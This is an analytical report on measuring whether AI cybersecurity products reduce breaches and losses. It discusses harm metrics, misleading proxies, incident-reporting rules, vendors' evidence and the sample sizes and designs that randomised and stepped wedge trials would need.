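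One proposal is for policymakers to measure harm, meaning financial loss, injury and death, disruption of services, and stolen information. Harm matters whichever theory of security is right, whereas the number of firms with AI monitoring is a useful measure only if that monitoring prevents losses. Many harms can also be expressed in dollars, and the public understands harms more easily than software flaws.

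Harm is hard to count. Thieves usually copy data without removing it, so the victim may not notice. Spies who tampered with SolarWinds' network management software in March 2020 went undiscovered until December. Even visible losses are hard to add up. When a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in 2024, one estimate put the cost to airlines at $860 million, yet Delta alone reported losses of at least $500 million.

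A few very large incidents can also hide an underlying trend. One researcher's list of 25 cyber catastrophes, each costing at least $800 million, has an average cost of $14.8 billion. If a country's ordinary losses fell from $10 billion one year to $8 billion the next, but a catastrophe of average cost struck in the second year, total losses would more than double to $22.8 billion. Conversely, a run of years without a catastrophe may be largely due to luck but be mistaken for better security.

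As with the totals that Debate Security compared, a fall in national losses would not show which policy or product had caused it.

### One office to do the counting

The Atlantic Council recommends that organisations already required to report incidents to the government update each report at least once, with a revised estimate of the harm and a note on how they arrived at it. It also recommends that one federal office gather the reports, work out common definitions and publish yearly figures on harm.

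The idea of a central office dates back to at least 2020, when the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up by Congress, recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. Economics has a similar arrangement, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices and calculates inflation, and the central bank uses the result to judge its policy. The Atlantic Council would instead expand the Office of Homeland Security Statistics, which already planned to publish figures on incidents at federal agencies.

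Enlarging that office would probably be quicker than founding a bureau. But the office would need firm guarantees of independence, because it is in the same department as CISA, which runs many of the programmes the office would evaluate. Either option would be better than the current arrangement, in which much of the public data comes from security vendors that could stop publishing at any time.

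### Healey's signs that defenders are gaining

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, proposes starting with the figures companies already publish. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (2024), he argued that security could not be measured nationally partly because leaders had never set a clear goal to measure against. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy set such a goal, to shift the advantage from attackers to defenders.

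Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, ask what people would expect to see if security were improving. They sort the signs into threat (what attackers can do), vulnerability (how exposed defenders are) and consequence (how much harm follows). Their figures come from Verizon and Mandiant, which report on breaches; Veracode, which scans software for flaws; Cobalt, which tests customers' defences; Cyentia, which studies incident data; and Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

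| Area | Expected sign | What the companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Fewer attacks succeed by tricking people | Verizon: about 25% fewer breaches of this kind |
| Threat | Defenders find intruders sooner | Mandiant: from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer obvious flaws | Veracode: 52% of applications had none of the most critical types in 2025, up from 32% in 2020 |
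| Vulnerability | Firms fix flaws sooner | Cobalt: from a median of 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Fewer incidents | Cyentia: about 6.5 times as many reported per quarter as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Smaller losses | Cyentia: median loss about 15 times as high as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Ransomware gangs earn less | Chainalysis: revenue down 35% in 2024 |

Measures of threat and vulnerability have mostly improved, while measures of consequences have mostly got worse. Healey and Jain still think defenders may be gaining. They suggest that better defences drive out weak attackers and leave fewer but more dangerous ones. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one. Perhaps expensive defences work for firms that can afford them, or perhaps attackers have moved on to easier victims.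 If they have moved on, large firms are safer but the economy as a whole may not be.

Some of the proposed indicators can be read either way. According to Google, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and five days in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as good news, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. But attackers may have become faster, which leaves defenders less time. If the figure had risen to 100 days, an optimist could have said that flaws were becoming harder to exploit. When a rise and a fall both count as progress, the claim of progress can't be tested, which is the fault Herley found in claims that a security measure is necessary.

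Healey and Jain respond to doubts about the data by saying that they are informing public policy, not doing science, and that trends deserve more trust when separate data sets agree. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier quotes Healey's summary that "trends are what matter, not specifics". Agreement between sources helps against random error, but much less against a bias the sources share, and most of these companies mainly have data on organisations that pay for security services.

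### How a proxy can improve while harm does not

Dwell time, the time an intruder goes unnoticed, shows the most impressive improvement. Finding intruders sooner should limit the damage, but dwell time also falls when attackers finish sooner or when ransomware gangs announce themselves by demanding money. Healey and Jain say that Mandiant's improvement remains after allowing for ransomware, which addresses the ransomware explanation but not the possibility that attackers are finishing sooner.

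A change in the mix of attacks can have the same effect. Suppose a country has 100 intrusions in a year, of which 60 go unnoticed for 200 days and 40 for five days. The median is 200 days. The next year, 60 intrusions again go unnoticed for 200 days, but the number that go unnoticed for five days rises to 80. The median falls to five days, although detection has not improved and there are 40 per cent more intrusions.

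Time to patch has a different weakness, because it matters only relative to how fast attackers move. Cobalt's median fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in its most recent figure, while Google's figure for attackers fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023. On these figures, the gap between attack and repair shrank from 49 days to 32. The two companies measure different flaws, so this is only a rough illustration, but a two-thirds cut in time to patch would have narrowed the gap by only about a third. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest repairs take, and an intruder may need only one unpatched machine.

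The share of known flaws that attackers exploit depends on how many flaws people find. Suppose attackers use 560 of 40,000 recorded flaws (1.4 per cent) one year and 700 of 100,000 (0.7 per cent) the next. The share halves even though the number of exploited flaws rises by a quarter. AI tools that report thousands of obscure bugs could produce this result, though the share held steady in 2026. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because one flaw may affect a single organisation while another, in a widely used program, may affect tens of thousands.

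The Atlantic Council gives a real example of a misleading share. One class of memory error fell from about half of the memory flaws that Microsoft patched in 2015 to 15 per cent in 2022. Microsoft's effort to remove that class had succeeded, but nearly every other kind of memory flaw increased over the same period. Those figures don't show whether Microsoft's customers suffered less harm.

### Twice the attacks and a fifth more breaches

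Suppose that attempted attacks on a country's businesses double in a year and breaches rise by 20 per cent.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Breaches | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Breaches per 100 attempts | 10 | 6 | −40% |

Using the same data, a newspaper could report that breaches are at a record high and a vendor could report that defences are 40 per cent more effective. The newspaper's figure is the right measure of how much businesses suffer. The vendor's figure is closer to a measure of how well businesses defend themselves, but only if the attempts in the two years were equally dangerous.

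Breaches per attempt can fall even when defences have not improved. If the first year's 1,000 attempts recur and again produce 100 breaches, and criminals add 1,000 crude emails of which 2 per cent succeed, there will be 120 breaches from 2,000 attempts, as in the table. The rate falls by 40 per cent, from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. Attempts are a poor denominator because they cost attackers almost nothing and because what counts as one depends on the security product. A vendor whose filter counts every junk email as a blocked attack can report a very low failure rate.

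A better denominator is a measure of what is at risk. The Atlantic Council suggests measuring fraud against individuals per head of population, and ransom payments by businesses relative to the size of the economy. In 2015 the political scientist Eric Jardine adjusted cybercrime figures for the growth of the internet and its users, and found that most had improved or at least not worsened. In the example above, the risk to a typical firm rose by 20 per cent if the number of firms stayed the same.

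The calculation also has to include the cost of each breach. If the average cost rose by a quarter while breaches rose by a fifth, total harm would rise by half (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). If attempts doubled, harm per attempt would still fall by a quarter. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the defences. The US government stepped up its operations against ransomware gangs during a period when Microsoft's figures seemed to show attacks nearly tripling. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them.

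A new duty to report incidents can raise the official count of breaches even when fewer occur. If 1,000 breaches happen in a year and victims report 30 per cent of them, the official count is 300. If a law then raises reporting to 60 per cent while breaches fall by 10 per cent to 900, the count rises by 80 per cent to 540. Part of the growth that Cyentia found since 2008 presumably comes from more disclosure by victims and from better detection. Statisticians can correct for changes in reporting by surveying a random sample of organisations before and after the law and asking what share of their breaches they reported.

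### What governments collect now

The United States is about to face this problem. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and hospitals to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

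The duty does not yet apply. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. It held more public meetings in June 2026, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target, which CISA also missed. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

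When the rule starts, the number of reports will jump whatever attackers do, so the first useful comparison will be between its second and third years. Victims will also know little about costs after only 72 hours. The proposal requires later updates, but the Atlantic Council could not tell whether those updates would record harm.

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has separately required companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those that matter to investors. The Atlantic Council counted nearly 200 incident reports filed by March 2025, including voluntary ones, and only seven gave a cost estimate. A company must judge how serious an incident is before it files, so it often already has some of the missing information.

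Britain has the best series for tracking trends because it comes from a survey of a random sample and doesn't rely on victims coming forward. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It found that 43 per cent of businesses had a "breach or attack" in the past year, the same as a year earlier and down from 50 per cent two years earlier.

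That category covers much more than intruders getting in. It includes phishing emails, which were all that half of the affected businesses had experienced. Cyber crime affected 19 per cent of businesses, and crimes other than phishing affected 3 per cent. People can therefore choose a figure to alarm customers or to reassure ministers.

In DSIT's survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and only one affected business in twenty put the cost above £4,000. IBM's average breach cost is in the millions because Ponemon studies different kinds of organisations and events. DSIT notes that rare, very expensive incidents are hard to capture in a survey of this size, that badly hit firms may decline to take part, and that firms cannot report breaches they have not noticed. It calls all its cost figures "perceived" because many organisations do not track what incidents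 cost them.

The Cyber Security Breaches Survey has a margin of error of 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points for most results on businesses. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, called the figures clear and insightful in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (March 2026), but found that DSIT did not explain their uncertainty plainly enough. The uncertainty matters for results such as the fall in the share of businesses hit by ransomware from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be good news if it lasts but rests on a few dozen victims in each year's sample.

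### Whether the records mention AI

None of these sources systematically records which AI tools a victim was using for security. DSIT asks organisations whether they use AI and how they manage its risks. It also reports on technical controls, including malware protection, firewalls and user monitoring, but does not separate products that use AI from those that don't. The SEC asks companies for the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of an incident, but not for a list of their defences.

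CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November 2026. As Mascellino describes it, the form has questions on whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and uses MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to describe what the attacker did. These questions cover the attack, not the products that failed to stop it. The 2022 act also requires victims to describe, where applicable, the defences they had in place. A victim could name an AI product there, but free-text descriptions would be hard for officials to count unless CISA added a standard question.

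Adding a question to the British survey would be easy, but DSIT would need to combine several years of answers. If a third of businesses used an AI security product that halved their risk of a cyber crime other than phishing, from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, one year's survey would detect the difference only about half the time.

CISA may eventually have enough incidents, but its reports will come only from victims, so they will have the same problem as At-Bay's figures on ransomware victims. CISA would therefore have to ask a random sample of the organisations the rule covers the same question, and compare victims with other organisations of similar size in the same sector.

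## A standard of evidence drawn from the cases

Official records do not yet show whether AI security products prevent breaches, so buyers have to judge vendors' claims by tests, surveys and insurance data. The table compares eight claims with the evidence behind them.

| Claim | What the evidence measures | Compared with | Who controlled the test | Strongest conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
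| Cylance: AI stops malware that rivals miss | Malicious files stopped | Five rival products | AV-TEST, a laboratory | It stopped more new malware than they did in one laboratory test |
| CrowdStrike: 100 per cent detection and protection | Steps of simulated attacks detected, attacks blocked | Ten other products | MITRE, though CrowdStrike prepared and adjusted its product | With preparation, it handles known attack methods well |
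| IBM: AI saves $1.93 million per breach | Victims' estimates of their costs | Breached organisations that said they used no AI | IBM and the Ponemon Institute | Organisations that use AI extensively report cheaper breaches |
| Microsoft: Copilot makes analysts faster and more accurate | Time and answers on staged attacks | Analysts without Copilot, chosen by chance | Microsoft | Copilot helps with set tasks in artificial conditions |
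| KnowBe4: training cuts clicks by 87 per cent | Clicks on simulated phishing emails | Customers' staff before training | KnowBe4 | Customers' staff click less after a year, for unknown reasons |
| At-Bay: firms with Google's email make fewer claims | Insurance claims | Clients with other email systems | At-Bay | Google's customers are a better risk for this insurer |
| Anthropic: AI gives defenders a durable advantage | Software flaws found, confirmed and fixed | Nothing | Anthropic, with outside firms checking some findings | The model finds real flaws faster than volunteers fix them |
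| Evolv: scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Weapons detected in a stadium test | Nothing | A university centre, with Evolv allegedly editing the report | The scanner finds some weapons and misses others |

None of the eight claims rests on a study that randomly assigned organisations to use a product or go without it and then compared their breaches. Microsoft randomly assigned Copilot but measured work on staged attacks, while IBM and At-Bay recorded real losses at organisations that had chosen their own products. Nobody appears to have published a study of an AI security product that combines random assignment with real losses.

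Most of the vendors measured a proxy and described it as protection. IBM measured an outcome but presented a difference between two groups as a saving.

Vendors also controlled publication in most of the cases. Microsoft and Anthropic published some unflattering figures about their own products, while Evolv allegedly had negative findings removed. So a vendor's involvement seems to matter less than whether outsiders can see the full results.

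### Matching the test to the claim

A sound calculation can measure something other than what a buyer wants to know. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, describe a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures. The researchers invented four firms, drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of 10,000, and found that 137 of the flaws affected the firms. The scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those 137. The share of attacks the measures stop is probably much lower, because the study assumed that firms install patches promptly and because real attackers do not pick flaws at random.

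Vendors' promises about AI mostly come down to four claims, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | Design | Comparison | Measure to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Detects more" | Run the same attacks and the same harmless activity against each product | The product the buyer already has | Detection rate and false positives at a single setting |
| "Saves analysts' time" | Give the tool to analysts or shifts at random in a working centre | The centre's usual tools | Minutes per alert and share of real attacks wrongly closed |
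| "Cuts the cost of a breach" | Give the product to organisations at random and follow all of them, breached or not | Organisations still waiting for the product | Total loss per organisation per year |
| "Prevents breaches" | The same, usually with several thousand organisations | Organisations still waiting for the product | Organisations breached in a year |

A laboratory can test whether a product detects more attacks, provided that someone other than the vendors picks the attacks after the vendors have handed over their products. Telling a detection rate of 95 per cent from one of 90 per cent takes about 430 attacks. Confirming a low false positive rate takes thousands of harmless actions.

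Claims about time need people. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, give a formula for comparing two averages. The number in each group is 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. If analysts' average times per alert have a standard deviation of 60 per cent of the mean, detecting a saving of 20 per cent takes

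2 × 0.6² × 7.85 / 0.2² ≈ 140 analysts in each group,

about twice as many as in Microsoft's trial with professionals. To catch attacks that analysts wrongly dismissed, the centre should also have experienced colleagues recheck a random sample of closed alerts, and plant staged attacks in the queue.

Claims about cost are easy to get wrong. Adam's *Quantifying ROI*, an article for the vendor Sophos, reports that insurance claims were on average 97.5 per cent smaller at organisations with a managed detection service than at those with only endpoint protection. Sophos commissioned the study and sells such services. Like IBM's figure, this one covers only organisations that suffered an incident, so the reduction would look larger if the service brought many small incidents to light.

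Averaging losses over all organisations, including those that lost nothing, avoids this problem. In 2025, 1.54 per cent of Coalition's policyholders made a claim and the average claim was $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance. That is about $1,790 per policyholder. A product that halved either the number of claims or their average size would reduce this to about $895. But a few huge claims make the average loss per policyholder vary widely. If the standard deviation of claims is twice their mean, detecting a given percentage fall in losses takes about five times as many organisations as detecting the same percentage fall in the number of claims.

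Evaluators testing a claim that a product prevents breaches should date each breach from when the attacker got in. A good detection tool finds intruders who arrived before it was installed, and dating breaches by discovery would count those breaches against the tool. The investigators who decide what counts as a breach should not know which organisations had the product.

### Conditions for a fair test

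Every test needs a named comparison. "Thirty per cent faster" means little unless the vendor says faster than what, and for an AI product the most informative comparison is often the same platform with the machine learning switched off. TechTarget's *Cybersecurity and the end of AI's Wild West era* says that companies rarely recorded clean baseline figures before they adopted AI. It also says that security chiefs now have enough data to tell which tools work, which is hard to believe if they don't know how things stood before. A buyer can establish a baseline by recording alerts, response times and known incidents for a few months before switching a product on.

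The evaluator should name the main measure publicly before the test begins. A useless product judged on ten unrelated measures has a 40 per cent chance of looking significantly better or worse on at least one. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, warn that researchers who run many tests and report only the successful one present a statistical outlier as a reliable finding.

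Products also need testing in their ordinary configuration, run by ordinary staff. Spring and colleagues describe a meter that showed people how strong their passwords were. People chose better passwords with it in a laboratory, but in a longer field study, on an account that mattered less to them, it made no discernible difference. A security product that the vendor's engineers have tuned for a test may likewise perform better in the test than in ordinary use. *Avoiding Pseudoscience in the Science of Security*, a presentation on research methods, includes among its features of a sound observation that the effect is not an artefact of the laboratory.

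Every result should include false positives, in a form that suits the claim. A detection test should give the number of false alarms per day, and a test of analysts' time should include the time senior colleagues spend on wrongly escalated alerts. A trial on losses should count harm that the product itself causes, such as the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024, which a count of breaches alone would have missed.

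Evaluators must be free to publish whatever they find, and their contract with the vendor should say so before anyone sees the data. Woods and Seymour point out that an insurer who names a bad product could face a defamation suit. Such a contract would reduce that risk too.

A result holds only for the version the evaluator tested. Spring and colleagues distinguish between repeating a test exactly, repeating it with one deliberate change, and reaching the same result by another method. A vendor that replaces its AI model should repeat its detection test with only the model changed, and then again with new attacks, because the new model may have been trained on the old ones. Tests of analysts' time are also practical to repeat, but breach trials are not, so after an update evaluators would have to check whether the product still does the things that seemed to prevent breaches, such as finding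 intruders within hours.

### How large a trial on breaches must be

The formula that Hickey and colleagues give for comparing two proportions is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of organisations in each group, *p₁* and *p₂* are the breach rates without and with the product, and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one.

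Suppose that 2 per cent of organisations suffer a breach each year and the product cuts this to 1.5 per cent. Both square roots come to about 0.185, so the top of the fraction is (2.80 × 0.185)² ≈ 0.27. Dividing by 0.005² gives about 10,800 organisations in each group. About 216 breaches would be expected without the product and 162 with it. If the product cuts the rate to 1 per cent, about 2,300 organisations in each group are enough, and the expected counts are 46 and 23.

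A trial that is too small can mislead even when it finds an effect. With 1,000 organisations in each group and a true fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 13 per cent. To be significant, the measured fall would have to be at least about 1.1 percentage points, more than twice the true one. If vendors run many small trials and publicise only the successes, buyers will see only exaggerated effects.

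Coalition's claim rates for 2025 show how much the size depends on whom the trial covers and what it counts.

| Claims counted | Yearly rate | Firms per group to detect a fall of a quarter | Firms per group to detect a fall of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, firms with revenue above $100 million | 5.72% | 3,650 | 790 |
| All claims, all firms | 1.54% | 14,100 | 3,000 |
| All claims, firms with revenue below $25 million | 1.21% | 18,000 | 3,900 |
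| Ransomware claims, all firms | 0.32% | 68,500 | 14,700 |

A trial among large firms is by far the cheapest, but its result may not apply to a small firm with no security staff. Detecting a 25% fall in ransomware would take more firms than Coalition has clients, though following the same firms for several years would reduce the number needed.

These figures assume that every firm given the product uses it. In a survey cited by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, 32.5 per cent of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their cyber policy. If only half of the firms switch on a product that halves the risk, the breach rate in their group falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the trial needs 10,800 firms in each group instead of 2,300. Dropping the firms that never switched it on would not solve the problem, because those that did are probably more careful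 in other ways.

### Rollouts in random order

An insurer or vendor can test whether a product works without denying it to anyone. In a stepped wedge trial, every participant eventually gets the product, in random order. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) traces the name to a study of hepatitis B vaccination in the Gambia. Vaccination teams introduced the vaccine in 17 steps, 10 to 12 weeks apart, so that researchers could compare about 61,000 vaccinated people with about 63,500 still waiting.

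An insurer could do the same with an AI email filter by dividing its clients at random into five waves and switching the filter on for one wave every three months. A fifth of the clients would have it for the first three months, then two-fifths, and so on, until everyone had it after a year. Because the groups with and without the filter would be unequal in size, the year would give 80 per cent of the information of one with two equal groups, by the usual formula. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent would therefore take about 27,000 clients instead of 21,600. At-Bay has close to 40,000 clients and Coalition more than 100,000.

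The insurer must compare clients with and without the filter in the same quarter, because risk changes over time. Coalition (2026) says that businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as they were five years ago, an average rise of about 15 per cent a year. At that pace, a filter that cut a firm's risk by 13 per cent would appear to do nothing if the insurer compared the year before it was installed with the year after.

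Organisations often introduce products in stages but miss the opportunity to randomise the order. Brown and Lilford describe Sure Start, a British programme for deprived areas. The government rejected a randomised trial because it thought it unacceptable to help some areas and not others, then introduced the programme in six waves between 1999 and 2003. Randomising the order would have been just as fair, and the evaluation would not have had to rely on a comparison group that differed in unknown ways.

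Insurers have already made the weaker comparison. Upfort, a security vendor, reports that an insurer's clients who used its email product made 19 per cent fewer claims than those who did not, and no ransomware claims. The clients had chosen whether to use it. The absence of ransomware claims could also be chance, since at Coalition's rate of 0.32 per cent a year, a group of 500 firms without special protection would have none in about one year out of five. The same insurer could have offered the product in random order at little extra cost. Sasha Romanosky of RAND has urged insurers to link application answers to later claims, as Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers* reports. That would make such a trial easier to run, but it would not replace the random order.

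Companies that run security for many customers could also switch on an AI triage tool for them in random order. A provider with a few hundred customers has too few breaches to compare, but it could measure how long intruders stay and how many real attacks its analysts first dismiss. It would have to keep the analysts from applying what they learn from the tool to customers who don't have it yet.

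A large company can also introduce a product to its departments in random order. It should compare the number of infected computers or stolen passwords in each department rather than breaches, because an intruder can enter through an unprotected department and move to a protected one, and that breach can't be attributed to either one.

Where no single organisation is large enough, several can pool their results. If three insurers each had 4,000 clients in each group, any one of them alone would have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. Together they would have about an 84 per cent chance. They would have to agree on the product, the definition of a breach and the main measure before starting, and publish even if one insurer was disappointed by its own result.

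### Objections to experiments in security

Daniel Woods, who co-wrote the review of 18 studies and works for Coalition, doubts that trials like those in medicine are possible. "No one wants to be in the control group without the intervention," he says in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*. He adds that the effect of a security control depends on who manages it and how, whereas an injection gives everybody the same dose.

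Withholding a product from a control group is most worrying when the product is already known to work. When nobody knows, the firms that wait are not clearly worse off, and they keep whatever protection they had. An evaluator can also agree in advance to stop the trial if one group does much worse. Spring and colleagues note that medical researchers work within ethical limits on experiments, and that the Menlo Report adapted those rules to research on computer networks. There are also precedents with lower stakes. *Cyber security advice in emails* (2025), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, reports a randomised trial of an email alert service. In another trial, the same team gave people security information as plain text, an infographic or a quiz, and compared them with a control group.

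Uneven use is a smaller problem than Woods suggests. A trial across thousands of firms measures a product's average effect as firms actually run it, which is what a buyer can expect before knowing how well its own staff will run it. The trial gives less information about how well the product could work when experts run it, so evaluators should record each firm's settings.

Another objection is that attackers adapt, so past results are a poor guide to future ones. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, answer that biologists also study opponents that evolve, and that nobody has proposed a better method than testing predictions against observations. Random assignment also helps, because both groups face the same attackers in the same months. A staggered rollout can reveal adaptation because, according to the *Primer for clinical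 researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, such trials can track how an effect changes over time. Evaluators would therefore see if the early waves lost their advantage.

A trial can overstate a product's benefit if attackers adapt by moving from protected firms to unprotected ones. Suppose two groups of 10,000 firms would each have 200 breaches without the product, and giving it to one group sends half of that group's attackers to the other. The protected group would then have 100 breaches and the other 300, so the trial would show a two-thirds reduction even though the total is still 400. Evaluators could check for this by giving the product to most firms in some regions or industries and few in others, then comparing total breaches.

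Products also change every few weeks, and critics say that a year-long trial evaluates a version no longer on sale. Spring and colleagues reply that security experiments can be very quick, and that a result is useful if it stays valid for longer than the test took. This works for detection tests, which a laboratory can rerun within days. For breaches, it makes more sense to test the subscription, including the year's updates, because that is what customers buy. A change as large as a new model would still make the result uncertain.

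Firms that wait for evidence may be left exposed, yet the evidence has to come from firms that have already bought. In a rollout trial, nobody has to wait longer than they would under the vendor's own schedule. Failing to test also does harm. Herley and van Oorschot note that organisations enforced the old advice on complex passwords for three decades with hardly any test of whether it worked. IBM has published the gap in breach costs between users and non-users of AI every year since 2023, which is long enough for several one-year trials.

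### Whether security can be a science

Herley and van Oorschot think security research has neglected lessons other sciences learned long ago. They say researchers treat mathematical proofs about a model as guarantees about real systems, and defend security measures with the kind of unfalsifiable claim Herley had already criticised. They found no trials showing better outcomes for people who follow advice about passwords or suspicious links, and they call the scientific evidence for antivirus software thin. They recommend claims about measured outcomes instead.

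Spring and colleagues agree with many of the recommendations but think the diagnosis rests on outdated philosophy. The demand that every claim be open to refutation comes from Karl Popper in the 1930s, and later philosophers found that scientists seldom work that way. Biologists and sociologists mostly explain how something happens, and a single contrary case rarely settles the matter. Spring and colleagues also do not accept that randomised trials are always better than other evidence, since researchers need to understand how a treatment works before they can design a good trial of it. Meteorology is a science even though meteorologists cannot create hurricanes for an experiment. Spring and colleagues prefer the broader term "structured observation", which includes case studies and natural experiments.

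For a buyer, the two positions are closer than they seem. Herley and van Oorschot are right that a vendor should say what result would prove it wrong, which is no burden unless the claim is empty. Spring and colleagues are right that buyers can have good reason to act without a randomised trial. Woods and Seymour accept the case for quick patching without one, because several studies with different data agree and the reason it works is well understood. A new AI product usually comes with an explanation of how it should help, but not yet with independent studies that agree it does.

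Knowing how a product works also helps to check a trial's result. If 10,800 firms with an AI detection tool have 162 breaches and 10,800 without it have 216, the tool should have stopped about 54 intrusions that would have become breaches, and its records should show roughly that many stopped attacks. If they show three, the gap is more likely due to chance or some other difference between the groups.
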